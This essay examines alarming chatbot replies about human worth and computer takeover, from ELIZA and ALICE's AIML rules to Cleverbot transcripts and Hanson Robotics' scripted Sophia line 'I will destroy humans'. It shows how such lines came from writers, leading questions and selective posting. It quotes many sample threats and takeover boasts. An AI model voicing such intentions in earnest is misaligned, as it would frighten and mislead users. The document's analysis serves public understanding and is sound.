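# Alarming chatbot answers about human importance and computer rule, and what they show

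## The programs, the questions and what an answer could show

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Chatbots have been on the public internet since the 1990s, and people have been asking them for about as long whether humans matter and whether computers will take over. Some of the answers are unsettling, and people have published them, sometimes as a joke and sometimes as a warning about what they believe the machines think of us.

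Anyone can look up the source of such an answer in one early program, ALICE, a chatbot that the programmer Richard Wallace launched in 1995. It works from a long list of rules, each of which pairs a pattern (the form of input it matches) with a template (the reply it gives). In the rule file that Wallace (2001) released as free software, the pattern "Are humans better than robots" has the template "No robots are superior." This almost certainly means "No, robots are superior", although read strictly, without the comma, it denies that any robot is superior. Many other replies in the file also drop the comma after "no", such as "No I am a robot."

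That answer could be a view, a threat, a joke or nothing at all. It is phrased as a view, a general claim about which of two groups is better. It looks more like a threat beside another line in the file, the reply to a user who calls ALICE stupid: "I will remember you said that when robots take over the World." There is also a good case that it is a joke, because one template describes ALICE as "a program, pretending to be a person, pretending to be a real robot", which fairly describes a comic persona (the character that a chatbot presents). Or it could be nothing, because the computer found one string of letters and printed another. ALICE replies "Yes, every response is preprogrammed" when a user types "You are programmed".

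The file is also decent evidence of what people were asking. In *Anatomy of ALICE*, his own account of the program, Wallace writes that the web supplied more samples of natural language than anyone had had before. One template describes the method: "My botmaster programs replies to questions people ask me." (The botmaster is the person who maintains the program.) Some patterns preserve what look like users' typing errors, such as "chatterbnot" and "gunna". The file contains at least nine patterns about robots taking over or holding the fate of the world in their hands, most likely because visitors kept raising the subject and the answers were written in response.

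### From ELIZA to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who repeats the patient's words back. The program looked for a keyword, split the sentence around it and inserted the pieces into a template. In Weizenbaum's example, "You are very helpful" becomes "What makes you think I am very helpful?" The same rule would turn "You are better than humans" into "What makes you think I am better than humans?" Weizenbaum had not given ELIZA any views on the matter, so its reply could not express one. Users still credited it with understanding, and the tendency to do this with simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect.

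In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY, a program that simulated a patient with schizophrenia. At a conference that year, researchers connected it to ELIZA, which simulated a therapist, and the two programs held a conversation.

ALICE (Artificial Linguistic Internet Computer Entity) came next, on 23 November 1995. Wallace accepts in *Anatomy of ALICE* that its basic design is comparable to ELIZA's, since both programs answer a stimulus with a response. But he points out that ALICE has more than 40,000 rules, while the original ELIZA had about 200. In 2000, 2001 and 2004, ALICE won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges rated programs on how human their conversation seemed.

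Jabberwacky instead learned from the people who used it, keeping what they typed and drawing on it for later replies. Rollo Carpenter wrote a first version for a Sinclair ZX81 home computer in 1982, with the replies fixed in the code. He began the learning version in 1988 and put it online in 1997. Two of its characters, George and Joan, won the Loebner Prize in 2005 and 2006. Carpenter renamed the program Cleverbot in 2008.

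Jason Hutchens entered MegaHAL in the 1998 Loebner contest. The program kept statistics on which words followed which in its users' typing and in any text files its owner gave it, and used them to generate new sentences. Many were gibberish, but some were better, such as "Chess is a fun sport, when played with shot guns." Nobody had written that sentence, and it is hard to say in what sense anybody could have meant it.

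The most widely used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on language models, which are neural networks trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. These models can discuss the importance of human beings at whatever length and in whatever tone the user likes.

To judge an alarming answer, the first thing to know about any of these programs is where it gets its sentences. On that score there are three kinds:

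- In a **scripted program**, such as ELIZA, PARRY or ALICE, people wrote the replies, or the frames for them, in advance.
- A **reply-copying program**, such as Jabberwacky or Cleverbot, answers with lines that earlier users typed in similar conversations.
- A **language model** composes new sentences, on the strength of the regularities it has picked up from its training text.

MegaHAL fits none of these well. It composed new sentences by counting short sequences of words, using no neural network and very little text. Much of that text came from its users, so it is closest to the programs that copied replies, though unlike Jabberwacky it copied fragments rather than whole lines.

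### What "I will rule the world" might reveal

A listener can learn very different things from the same sentence, depending on who says it and why. An actor might say "I will rule the world" while playing a villain, a parrot might repeat it from its owner's cartoons, and a man might say it seriously to his sister over dinner. A written record of the words would look the same in all three cases. To judge what they show, it helps to distinguish four things.

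One question is where the words came from. The actor's came from a playwright and the parrot's from the television. The man may have made his up or picked them up from the same cartoon as the parrot. An investigator can sometimes find the origin, but that alone doesn't settle whether the speaker means the words, because people often mean words they have borrowed.

An answer could also show a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions, whether or not a view lies behind it. The parrot has a disposition if it produces its line whenever the doorbell rings, and so does the actor, who produces his on cue. Dispositions can matter a good deal in practice. A chatbot that reliably told unhappy users that human beings are worthless could do harm whether or not it had anything that could be called an opinion, and its makers would have good reason to fix it.

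A view is something a system takes to be true or good, and it affects more than one sentence of the system's output. If the man at dinner really thinks he is fit to rule, that belief will also affect what he says about elections or his boss, whereas the actor's line won't affect what he says later in the pub.

An intention is a settled aim that guides what a system does later. The man could be sure that he deserves the world and do nothing to get it. If he also intends to get it, he will at some point start recruiting or raising money, and when one scheme fails he will try another.

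With questions about computer rule, it is easy to mistake a view for an intention. A person can answer yes to "Will robots take over?" with dread, because the question is about what will happen, whereas "Are you going to take over?" is about the plans of whoever answers. In Wallace's file, these are two separate patterns with the same template: "It seems like an inevitable outcome of evolution." From a person, that would be an evasive and rather sinister reply to the question about plans, but in ALICE it shows only that somebody used a line twice. With questions about human importance, it is similarly easy to mistake ability for worth. When a user asks ALICE whether it is smarter than humans, the reply cites its memory capacity, but having more memory than a person, as a library does, is no reason to think that people don't matter.

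### Four checks

Four checks help determine which of these an answer shows. ALICE's claim that robots are superior is a good first case because the evidence is public.

The first thing to check is who wrote the words. In this case, a person typed the sentence into a file that lists "Dr. Wallace" as its author. With a reply-copying program, the author is some earlier user, whom nobody outside the company is likely to identify. A language model may produce a sentence that nobody wrote, though a very large number of people wrote things like it.

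The next check is whether the answer returns when someone repeats or rewords the question, which bears mainly on disposition. The rule about humans and robots has only one reply, so the same words bring the same answer every time. But for many remarks that begin with "robots", ALICE picks at random from three replies: "Robots rule." and two harmless requests to hear more about robots. A user who published "Robots rule." as ALICE's opinion would be reporting just one of the three replies it could have given to the same remark.

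Rewording the question is more likely to change the answer. "Are people better than robots?" does not match the rule. "Are robots better than humans?" matches a broader one, which turns it into a question about ALICE itself and looks for a reply to that. Some of the neighbouring rules do produce similar answers. When asked whether it is smarter than a human, ALICE returns "Yes I am smarter than all the humans." ALICE therefore has some disposition to boast, but only on questions for which somebody wrote a boast.

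The most relevant check for whether an answer reflects a view is whether it fits the system's other answers. ALICE's answers don't fit together well. It tells a user who calls it a god "No I am a mere robot," and one who dislikes robots "That's too bad. We like humans." Those replies could perhaps be consistent with a modest and kindly belief in robot superiority, but others contradict each other outright. When asked how many words are in its vocabulary, ALICE answers around 30,000, but when asked how many words it knows, it answers approximately 8,000. One such contradiction would not show that a person has no views, but a person who notices it can usually be brought to drop one of the two claims. Nothing in ALICE compares the two numbers, and a user who pointed out the contradiction would only trigger another rule.

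The last check, and the most important one for intentions, is whether the answer matches what the system does. ALICE threatens to remember an insult until the robots take over, but the template containing that threat has no instruction to save anything. Some of Wallace's other templates do store information. For example, one of two possible replies to "You are dumb" saves the word "critical" as a note on the user's personality. The other reply announces a "Message to all Robots" that gives the user's name and the offence, but the rule has no instruction to send a message. Other templates suggest that conversations were logged, but they name the botmaster as the reader.

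A program that can only print replies provides little evidence for this check. A language model with access to email or a company's code provides far more, because it can act either in line with what it has written or against it.

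## Published conversations and what they leave out

Few chatbots have a public rule file like ALICE's. For most of the alarming replies in circulation, the only evidence is a full or partial transcript that somebody chose to publish. It makes sense to read a transcript like a medical case report on a single patient. A case report shows that something can happen and describes the circumstances so that other doctors can look for a cause, but it doesn't show how common the thing is. Transcripts don't show that either, and most of them describe the circumstances much less well.

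### Typed conversations

In *Chatbots Are Getting Unsettlingly Good at Conversations*, Wu asked Rose, a scripted program that had won the Loebner Prize in 2015, "Do you believe AI will take over the world?" Rose replied, "They already have."

Those two lines could easily be shared on their own, but Wu published many more, and the others make the reply look much less like an announcement. Rose had already claimed to be a human being and to disbelieve in "strong A.I.", and had remarked that "nothing yet is really intelligent." It had also brought up a takeover itself, one turn earlier, by mentioning "all the fuss about A.I. supposedly taking over the world one day". When Wu then asked whether people should regulate AI, Rose replied "I'm sorry. I can't do that." This is nearly what the computer HAL tells an astronaut in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and it doesn't answer the question. A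 little later Rose gave four replies in a row that were each a single full stop, and then quoted a consulting fee of $250 an hour. However, Wu does not say how often she tried the question or whether she cut anything.

Valentine, in *When the Chatbots Come to Greet Us*, is more open about her editing. She interviewed Suzette, which won the Loebner Prize in 2010, and began by asking whether it had ever dreamed of being a moth. Suzette tried to change the subject to food. When Valentine protested that she wanted to discuss the future of artificial intelligence, it replied "Computers are as smart as humans", and added that it would never pass as intelligent, "But neither would most humans." Two turns later it said it liked Asahi beer. Valentine says she erased one line of this conversation, in which Suzette suggested talking about clothes, and lost the first two lines of another, with Cleverbot.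 Readers can judge that neither gap matters much only because she described what was missing.

The order of the options in a question can also decide a chatbot's answer. In March 2012 Bentley, in *Three Conversations with Computers*, told iGod, a chatbot with the persona of God, that a hurricane was coming and it could save only one thing it loved, "your car or your mother". After some muddle iGod replied "The first one, I think." When Bentley asked whether it would really save the car, it replied "Interesting deduction." The first reply would fit any question that offers two options, so it need not reflect a judgement about what a human being is worth, shocking as it looks. If Bentley had put the mother first, the same reply would have meant saving her, but he didn't try that order.

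Probably in 2009 or soon after, a user of the Straight Dope message board posted a conversation with Cleverbot in a thread called *The "cleverbot" AI bot scam...!* The user had asked, "How much is a soul worth?" Cleverbot replied that it depended on the person, then added, "The 3 people that I killed today were worthless." Asked at once whether it was dangerous, it replied, "Nope, I'm totally harmless, as well you know." Cleverbot was most likely repeating an earlier user's joke. The same four exchanges could have been presented as a warning, but the user wasn't frightened and offered them as proof that the program rambles, commenting, "I've had better conversations with a rock."

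Users can also plant a line for a chatbot to repeat. In another forum thread, *"Cleverbot" and the Turing Test*, the user who started the discussion describes waiting for Cleverbot to make an odd remark, which happened to be about the distance from the earth to the sun, and answering it with "How many pounds of flax?" One exchange later, the user typed Cleverbot's remark back to it, and Cleverbot replied "How many pounds of flax?" Anyone could do this with a threat instead and publish only the last two lines. The same user had made a longer version of the trick work only a few times, and the post gives no example of it because it failed that day. People who post transcripts rarely mention such failures.

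### Two interviews with robots

The most famous early replies came from two robots with human faces, built by Hanson Robotics, a company founded by the sculptor and roboticist David Hanson. One was an android modelled on the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. It appeared on American public television in 2011, almost certainly in the episode that KPBS's *NOVA scienceNOW* (2011) lists for 23 February. PBS's *What's The Next Big Thing?*, the episode's page, describes robots that "carry on conversations, even make jokes", and notes that the programme is no longer available to stream.

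The reporter asked the android whether robots would take over the world. According to The Daily Dot's *Sci-fi author's robotic clone plans to keep humans in a 'people zoo'*, it called him a friend and promised to be good to him. It said, "Even if I evolve into Terminator, I'll still be nice to you," and promised to keep him "warm and safe in my people-zoo", where it could watch him for old times' sake. Some retellings leave out most of the friendliness. Emerj's *Screw Electric Sheep! Androids Dream of People Zoos* omits the Terminator line, so the zoo comes directly after "Don't worry".

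It is hard to tell who wrote this. According to Emerj, the android had some pre-written replies and could also search a database of almost 20 of Dick's novels, along with his speeches and conversations, using latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique for finding passages with related meanings. The zoo may have come from one of the novels, but Dick can't have written the whole reply, because he died in 1982 and it mentions *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984. Either someone at the company wrote it or the program took at least part of it from somewhere else. A human writer seems to me a much more likely source of "Geez, dude" than a database search.

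That guess fits what the company's writers were doing. In *Sophia Robot*, Riccio (2021) describes his work on characters for Hanson's machines. The early robots often misheard people or froze, so he wrote stock replies to make a failure look like part of the character. The Einstein robot would apologise and say it had been thinking about black holes, and the Dick robot would turn paranoid and demand to know whether the other speaker was really human. According to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick*, the company lost the original Dick robot on a flight in 2005 and developed a new version in 2011, so the one that went on television may not have used Riccio's lines. Still, a good likeness of Dick would have had to sound at least a little uneasy about robots.

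The company's writers also gave a takeover line to Bina48, a robot portrait of a living woman. Riccio reprints the reply that he and Hanson wrote for the prompt "What happens when you see a human face?" The reply is a long and fairly thoughtful explanation of why humanlike robots disturb people, but it includes "I'm going to take over the world someday" near the end. A visitor who asked about faces and got that answer might well think the robot had accidentally revealed a real intention.

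The other famous reply came from Sophia, which Hanson showed at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, in March 2016. In an interview filmed by CNBC, he asked whether it wanted to destroy humans. Inverse's *This Humanoid Robot Used SXSW to Gather Data on Humans* gives the answer as "OK, I will destroy humans." Digital Trends' *'I will destroy all humans,' Audrey Hepburn-inspired robot tells its creator* adds "all" to both the question and the answer. Riccio has "Okay, yes, I want to destroy humans". The small difference between "I will" and "I want" matters to anyone trying to read an intention into the reply, because "I will" expresses a plan and "I want" a wish. Digital Trends also dates the people-zoo interview to September, although it had aired in February.

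Mic's *Startlingly Creepy and Lifelike Robot Named Sophia Wants to "Destroy All Humans"* took the reply as a sign of the android's intelligence. Riccio, however, lists "Okay, I want to destroy humans" among the lines that Audrey Brown, Sophia's main writer in its early days, wrote to "draw media attention", along with one about a "plan to dominate the human race". Riccio was not on the writing team in 2016, so he is reporting his colleagues' work. But he later worked with them as the company's creative director, and he has no obvious reason to invent a story that makes Sophia look less clever.

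Viewers could not tell this by watching. Riccio quotes Ben Goertzel, the company's former chief scientist, on three ways Sophia could talk: by playing a script written for the occasion, by choosing among templates as a chatbot does, and by using an experimental reasoning system. About 90% of its early events were scripted. Later interviews could mix these methods, and Hanson Robotics carries an account of one in which a company operator, who had the topics in advance, oversaw the conversation. Even the makers could be unsure where an answer had come from. In 2019, Sophia answered a question about love by saying that it didn't have sex. Futurism's *Sophia the Robot Says She Doesn't Have Sex, Confusing Creators* (2019) reports that the company investigated internally and concluded that the robot had confused love with sex and that nobody had scripted the line.

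### Leading questions

Hanson asked Sophia a leading question, which is one that supplies the answer so that the other party only has to agree. His question already mentioned destroying humans, and Sophia added little more than "OK". Many courts don't let lawyers ask their own witnesses leading questions, because a "yes" shows little about what the witness would have said unprompted.

Mic reports that Hanson was joking and added "please say 'no'". But that plea makes a "yes" funnier, and anyone who has seen a robot film would expect one. If Brown wrote the reply for exactly this question, the exchange was a scripted joke.

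The program may instead have built the line from a template, without anyone writing it for the occasion. "OK" is an odd answer to a question about what one wants, but a natural way to accept an order. A rule that turned "destroy humans" into "OK, I will destroy humans" would also turn "water the plants" into "OK, I will water the plants", and neither reply would express a desire. The obvious test is to ask "Do you want to protect humans?" and see whether the robot agrees to that too. The reports of the interview don't mention Hanson asking it.

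Cleverbot gave in to a leading question more openly. A user in the thread about the Turing test asked whether it was a Republican. Cleverbot asked the same question back, and when the user persisted, it replied "Ok fine I'm a republican." The reply is little evidence of a political preference, and Sophia's "OK" deserves about as little weight.

Sophia sounded harmless when the questions were more open. The Christian Science Monitor's *Robot Sophia could be a glimpse into the future* (2016) reports that at the same festival Sophia said it hoped to go to school, make art and have a family, and Inverse quotes it as saying it wanted to be "a good partner to humans". The following year, in Lisbon, Edwards asked it some unplanned questions for *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia* (2017). When he asked whether it liked human beings, it said "I love them", and when he asked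 why, it said "I am not sure I understand why yet." When he asked whether it had once said it would kill all humans, it replied that it was full of "the purest altruistic intentions".

Sophia's friendly answer to "Do you like human beings?" deserves the same skepticism as the threat. That question is leading too, and the company had writers for friendly answers as well as hostile ones. At a business summit in Beijing in 2018, someone asked Sophia whether people should worry about it taking over the world. It replied "Oh, that question again!" and talked about cooperation. Riccio prints the exchange as the writing team's work, with the smiles marked in the script.

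### The conversations nobody posted

Even if every published transcript were complete and every question neutral, readers would still see a very unrepresentative sample of what chatbots say. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives an alarming reply to 1 in 200 questions about computer rule, and that 10,000 people each ask one. About 50 will get an alarming reply, and about 9,950 will get a dull, evasive or friendly one.

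People are far more likely to post a chatbot conversation if it contains an alarming reply. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 conversations contain one, and that people post one in five of those but only one in a thousand of the rest. There would then be 10 alarming transcripts and about 10 dull ones online. A reader who found all 20 would think that the chatbot gives alarming replies in half of its conversations, when the true figure is 0.5 per cent. In practice the reader would probably find only the alarming ones, because people rarely pass on the others.

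A persistent user can produce the same effect alone. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 200 chance of an alarming reply, someone who tries 20 times has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one, and someone who tries 139 times has slightly more than a 50% chance. This assumes a program whose replies vary, unlike an ALICE rule with a single reply. A published transcript of the successful attempt would look the same as one from someone who asked only once and got an alarming reply.

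None of this shows that the real rate is low. Fifty alarming transcripts could come from 10,000 conversations with the program in the example, or from 100 conversations with a program that gives an alarming reply half the time. To know which, a reader needs the number of people who asked and the replies the others got, which a collection of striking transcripts doesn't include.

The few uneventful conversations that were published give some idea of what is usually missing. The afternoon iGod chose the car, Bentley also tried to interest Jabberwacky in Alan Turing, and it asked whether he knew that the Philippines has 7,100 islands. ALICE asked him for his middle name. When Wu asked Cleverbot about the future of AI, it replied "Why are you calling me that." Thompson's *I Chat, Therefore I Am* describes an experiment in which the magazine Discover had ALICE and Jabberwacky talk to each other,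 with the editors supplying only the opening question of each snippet. Jabberwacky asked whether ALICE loved its creator, and ALICE replied that "ALICE loves everyone and everything." When Jabberwacky was asked in turn whether the two of them would ever fool people into thinking they were alive, it replied "No."

These conversations aren't a fair sample either. Bentley was arguing that chatbots will never be intelligent, so a boring conversation helped his case. Discover promised its readers unaltered text, but its editors may have left out other snippets. A fair estimate would require fixing the questions and the number of attempts beforehand, then publishing every reply.

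A single genuine transcript still shows that the program can produce that sentence in that context. This refutes any claim that it never would, and gives the program's maintainers a place to start investigating. With Cleverbot, they would start by looking for whoever typed the line about the three dead people.

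## The written replies of ALICE and other scripted programs

When a scripted program gives an alarming answer, the explanation is in the script. ELIZA's script shows this in its simplest form and includes a rule for users who mention computers.

### ELIZA's method

To turn "You are very helpful" into a question, ELIZA scanned the sentence for keywords and kept the one Weizenbaum had ranked highest. It then used a decomposition rule to split the sentence around that keyword and a reassembly rule to put some of the pieces into a ready-made frame.

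Some rules responded to a single keyword and ignored the rest of the sentence. Wallace explains in *Anatomy of ALICE* that the word "mother" anywhere in a remark could trigger "Tell me more about your family." The word "computer" worked similarly in ELIZA's script, where Weizenbaum gave it the highest rank. The replies to it included "Do computers worry you?" A user who asked ELIZA whether computers would take over the world could therefore expect a question about their own worries, which was reasonable for a therapist to ask and not newsworthy.

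ELIZA's users read a lot into such replies, but the script asserted almost nothing, so any opinions came from the users themselves. ALICE's writers kept ELIZA's pattern matching and added thousands of assertions.

### How ALICE picks a reply

ALICE's rules are written in AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), which Wallace designed with other volunteers. Each rule, or category, has a pattern and a template, and can also have a condition about the context. A pattern contains only words and wildcards (asterisks or underscores). Each wildcard stands for one or more words, so "ROBOTS ARE *" matches both "Robots are dangerous" and "Robots are my favourite thing about Japan".

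Several patterns often fit the same sentence, so the program needs an order of preference. It reads the sentence from left to right. At each word it first tries any pattern with an underscore in that position, then any pattern with that exact word, and last any pattern with an asterisk. If a choice doesn't lead to a full match, the program backs up and tries the next one. Wallace compares this to the folders on a computer, with each word of a pattern opening a folder and the template as the text file at the end.

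The matching order can decide which of two different replies a user sees. Wallace's 2001 file has the patterns "ROBOTS WILL NEVER * WORLD" and "ROBOTS WILL NEVER TAKE *", and both fit "Robots will never take over the world." At the fourth word, the exact match on "take" takes priority over the asterisk, so ALICE replies with a remark, popularly attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM, that there was a world market for about five computers. If the user types "rule" instead of "take over", the other pattern applies and ALICE replies "A lot of thinkers would disagree with you." The replies differ only because of the verb, though the first might look like a cleverer argument provoked by the user.

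A template can be plain text or contain instructions. The most important instruction for this subject is the reduction, which AIML marks with a tag named "srai". It rewrites the user's sentence as a different one and restarts the search. For example, "Do you know who Socrates is?" becomes "Who is Socrates?", and "Howdy" becomes "Hello". This saves labour because a writer needs only one reply for different phrasings of the same question or greeting.

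Other instructions choose a reply at random from a list or store something for later. ALICE doesn't store much. It keeps the last sentence of its own reply so that it can match a "yes" to the question being answered. It also keeps the current topic, a few facts about each user, such as a name, and whatever "it" or "he" last referred to. This is enough to get through a knock-knock joke. Wallace argues that most casual conversation between people needs no more than this, since each reply usually depends only on the remark before it.

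When no other pattern fits the user's input, ALICE uses a lone asterisk, which matches anything. The template for this pattern is a list of questions to change the subject, including "What's your sign?" and one about when the user thinks artificial intelligence will replace lawyers. ALICE could therefore bring up machines replacing people simply because it had no more specific rule for what the user typed.

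### One question, followed through the file

Suppose a user types "Are computers going to take over the world?" Going by the 2001 file by Wallace, the program does the following:

1. It matches "are" and "computers" exactly and arrives at the pattern "ARE COMPUTERS *". The asterisk takes up the remaining words, "going to take over the world".
2. The template is a reduction. It attaches those words to "are you", which gives "Are you going to take over the world?", and the search starts again.
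3. This sentence fits "ARE YOU GOING TO TAKE OVER *". The template is plain text, and ALICE prints it: "It seems like an inevitable outcome of evolution."

ALICE also used other files, and a more exact rule in one of them would have come first.

The second step turns a question about computers in general into one about the program itself. The user wanted a forecast, but the program looked up its reply to questions about its own plans. The subject of that reply is a vague "it", which suits either question, so the user cannot detect the switch.

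More than thirty rules in the file make this kind of switch, from computers, robots or artificial intelligence to "you". "Are computers alive?" gets the reply "Yes I sure am alive", with the user's name and a remark about how great it is. "Are computers going to kill us?" gets "My programming prevents that," which covers only ALICE, though the question was about computers in general. The rules also don't check grammar, so "Do you think computers should vote?" becomes "Can you should vote?"

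The asterisk in the last pattern matches anything after "take over", so a user who asks "Are robots going to take over the washing-up?" will also get the reply that it seems like an inevitable outcome of evolution.

### Forecasts, boasts and plans

In the 2001 file, the question "When will robots take over the world?" has the fixed reply "Sometime within our lifetime." A neighbouring rule accepts any verb between "when will robots" and "world" and gives nearly the same answer, so ALICE would also predict that robots will feed the world in our lifetime. It gives almost the same forecast for the replacement of lawyers. If a user asserts that robots will take over the world, ALICE replies, "If you believe Bill Joy and Hans Moravec, we will." Joy, a computer scientist, had published a widely read warning about robotics in 2000, and Moravec, a roboticist, had predicted that robots would surpass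 people. The reply attributes the view to these two well-known men, but the word "we" makes it sound like a boast.

The claim that robots are superior is one of the more direct replies about humans and robots. The general rule for remarks that begin with "humans" works much more like ELIZA, replacing "humans" with "robots" and putting "what if" in front. It turns "Humans are important" into "What if Robots are important" and "Humans are worthless" into "What if Robots are worthless." Someone could publish the first reply as a challenge to human importance and the second as a defence of it, although both come from the same template.

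Insults trigger ALICE's boasts. The script answers "Robots are stupid" with "No we are superintelligent." It treats "Stupid machine" and "Stupid robot" as "You are stupid", the remark that prompts ALICE's threat to remember the insult when robots take over. Most other remarks of the form "Robots are ..." get the reply "Fortunately we have no emotions." How sinister that reply sounds depends on the user's adjective. It would be a mild joke after "Robots are efficient", but it is one of the most sinister lines in the file after "Robots are dangerous".

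The file also makes ALICE sound secretive. ALICE can reply "I can't disclose all of my plans yet" to any question that begins "Do you plan to," including "Do you plan to visit Spain?"

The best-known kind of ambition appears in a file that the ALICE A.I. Foundation (2011), the organisation behind the program, released ten years later. When a user asks "What is your goal?", ALICE chooses at random from six items, one of which is itself a list of five. Three of those five are variations on "My goal is to become smarter than humans and immortal." If every item in a list is equally likely to be chosen, the chance of getting one of the three is 1/6 × 3/5, or one in ten. Five times in six, the user gets a more ordinary ambition, such as "I have thought about a career in journalism."

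The remaining two replies in the shorter list are about serving as an interface for people and replacing Windows. In the 2011 file, any question that begins "Do you want to replace" gets one of three answers, which name the GUI and mouse, Windows, or Microsoft as the thing to replace. The question "Do you want to replace human beings?" can therefore get the answer about Microsoft. The 2001 file already has "My idea is to replace Windows with Chat Robots."

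This is a better candidate for a settled aim than world domination, because it appears consistently in several replies. But it looks very much like the aim of the people who wrote the rules. They gave ALICE away as free software and, as Wallace explains, deliberately borrowed the methods of Linux, a free rival to Windows. The theme with the most rules is even more modest. Dozens of patterns, including "Can I marry you?", lead to an invitation to download ALICE.

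### Rules that contradict each other

Somebody who wanted to prove that ALICE was harmless could do it from the same file as somebody who wanted to prove the opposite. These pairs are all from the 2001 file:

| If the user types | ALICE replies | But if the user types | ALICE replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you kill? | "A robot may not harm another living entity." | What are the laws of robotics? | A list that includes "A robot shall destroy all humans." |
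| Robot, open the door. | "I will obey your command." | What is the first law of robotics? | "A robot shall disobey all humans." |
| Do not lie to me. | "Robots cannot lie." | Robots are not allowed to lie. | "A robot has its own free will, you know." |
| Robots are stupid. | "No we are superintelligent." | What do you want to be when you grow up? | "I want to become a superintelligent robot." |

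The first two rows play on the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his stories in the 1940s. Under the first law, a robot must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. The other two require it to obey people and protect itself, unless this conflicts with a more important law. The reply to "Do you kill?" is a loose version of the first law. Another template reverses that law: "The robot shall always harm humans or through inaction allow them to be harmed." When a user asks whether ALICE likes Asimov, it replies that it has the three laws in its programming.

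Even the upside-down laws are inconsistent. In the full list, disobedience comes first and destruction second. One of the rules for the first law matches this order, but a more general one gives destruction as the first law. The third law in the list, "All robots are created equal," parodies the American Declaration of Independence, which makes it hard to take the other two as a programme of action.

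The general rules also match questions that have nothing to do with robots. The list of laws is the reply to any question that fits the pattern "WHAT ARE THE THREE *". Going by this file alone, ALICE would answer "What are the three branches of government?" by saying that a robot shall disobey all humans and destroy all humans. It would answer "What is the first law of thermodynamics?" with "Robots shall destroy all humans." A transcript of that exchange would be alarming because the threat would seem to come from nowhere, but the cause would be a missing rule about physics.

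### Lines from films

Much of ALICE's robot persona comes from science fiction, above all from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the film, the computer HAL runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew. Rose also echoed HAL's refusal to an astronaut. HAL boasts that computers of its series have never made a mistake. In the 2001 file, ALICE makes the same boast for "the ALICE series", which has "a perfect operational record", and another reply says, "We are for all practical purposes, flawless." The film's boast is about a computer that has just wrongly predicted a fault in an antenna unit. Users who don't recognise the reference miss the joke about unreliable machines and hear only arrogance.

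Other borrowings are longer. As an astronaut disconnects it, HAL recites where and when it became operational, names its instructor and offers to sing a song he taught it. ALICE's reply to "Tell me about yourself" covers the same points in the same order, with blanks for ALICE's own birthplace, birthday and maker. Its reply to "What are you?" closely follows a television presenter's introduction of HAL. The presenter mentions that some experts prefer to say HAL mimics the human brain. ALICE omits this and claims to reproduce the brain's capabilities "with greater speed and accuracy".

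The 2011 file, from ten years later, still contains references to the film. In it, a question about "the A E" something gets the answer that it is a fundamental communications module. This makes sense only to someone who remembers that the antenna part in the film is the AE-35 unit.

The 2001 file also has lines about robots and computers taking over in other stories. It calls *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", "the original Terminator story". It sums up *The Forbin Project*, a film about a defence computer that seizes control, as "Chat robots take over the world, 1969." One template parodies American emergency broadcast tests: "If this had been an actual robot, you would have been instructed to obey."

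To produce these replies, the writers needed to have seen the same films as their visitors and to know what a visitor would expect a robot to say. They did not need to believe that robots would take over.

### Who wrote the lines, and for whom

Wallace writes in *Anatomy of ALICE* that more than 500 volunteers helped develop the program. The individual rules are unsigned, so it is usually impossible to know whether Wallace or a volunteer wrote a particular line, or whether anyone gave it much thought.

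How they chose what to write is much clearer. ALICE logged its conversations, and a process Wallace calls targeting picked out remarks that had matched only a wildcard pattern. The software suggested a more specific pattern by adding one more word from the remark, and the botmaster typed a reply, handling the most common cases first. For example, if "ARE YOU *" had caught many questions about taking over, the software would have suggested "ARE YOU GOING *", and further rounds could have lengthened it to the pattern now in the file. The method works this way, but it is a guess that this rule was written using it.

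Scripted replies worked because people are more predictable than one might think. The frequency of remarks roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common remark turns up about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. Wallace found that about 2,000 words covered 95% of the first words people typed to ALICE, and that on average only about two words were likely to follow each first word. A writer who answered the most common questions first could therefore cover a large share of what visitors typed. This also makes a prepared answer about robots taking over rather poor evidence of what its writer believed.

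Wallace compares writing ALICE's replies to writing drama. As a teenager with no interest in sport, he learned to answer "Did you see the game last night?" with "No, who won?", which kept the conversation going without showing knowledge or interest. He recommends the same approach for ALICE's general replies, which should suggest that the program has understood the question and should not offend anyone. The reply "Robots shall destroy all humans" arguably could offend people.

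ALICE's description of its audience helps to explain why such lines are there anyway. The 2001 file sorts visitors into three categories. Category A visitors are abusive, and swear at the program or treat it as a slave. Category B visitors are average users, perhaps half of them under 18, who mostly enjoy the conversation. Category C visitors are computer experts, who complain that ALICE is just like ELIZA. The template compares these experts to film critics who can't suspend their disbelief, and includes the line "I was created for category B clients."

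In *Anatomy of ALICE*, Wallace estimates that the abusive group made up 10 to 20 per cent of visitors and the average group 60 to 80 per cent. The threat to remember an insult suits the abusive group because it answers people who have just been rude, as does a warning that ALICE records all conversations. The forecasts and film jokes suit the average visitors, some of whom stayed for as many as 800 exchanges. These visitors used ALICE for entertainment, and replies about taking over the world are more entertaining than a statement that it has no plans.

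The writers also wanted to win the Loebner Prize. Hugh Loebner agreed to sponsor the contest in 1990, and it was first held in Boston the following year. In Wallace's account of the 2001 contest, ten judges each spent about 15 minutes at each of ten terminals, eight running programs and two operated by people, and ranked all ten from least to most human. ALICE ranked highest among the programs, and one judge placed it above one of the people.

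The contest rewarded replies that sounded human, whether or not they were true. Wallace openly presents ALICE as part of a long tradition of deception in AI. He originally called the program PNAMBIC, short for "Pay no attention to that man behind the curtain", a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The contest explains ALICE's small talk and evasions better than its boasts about robot rule, which were probably meant for ordinary visitors. A judge who read "we are superintelligent" would have known at once that the reply came from a program.

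### The 2001 and 2011 files

Both files now circulate as reposts. The 2001 copy is on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, and the 2011 copy is in a code repository for Pisi Linux, a free operating system. The licence lets anyone change the code, so a repost could differ from the original release. The 2011 copy has at least one error, a rule nested inside another rule.

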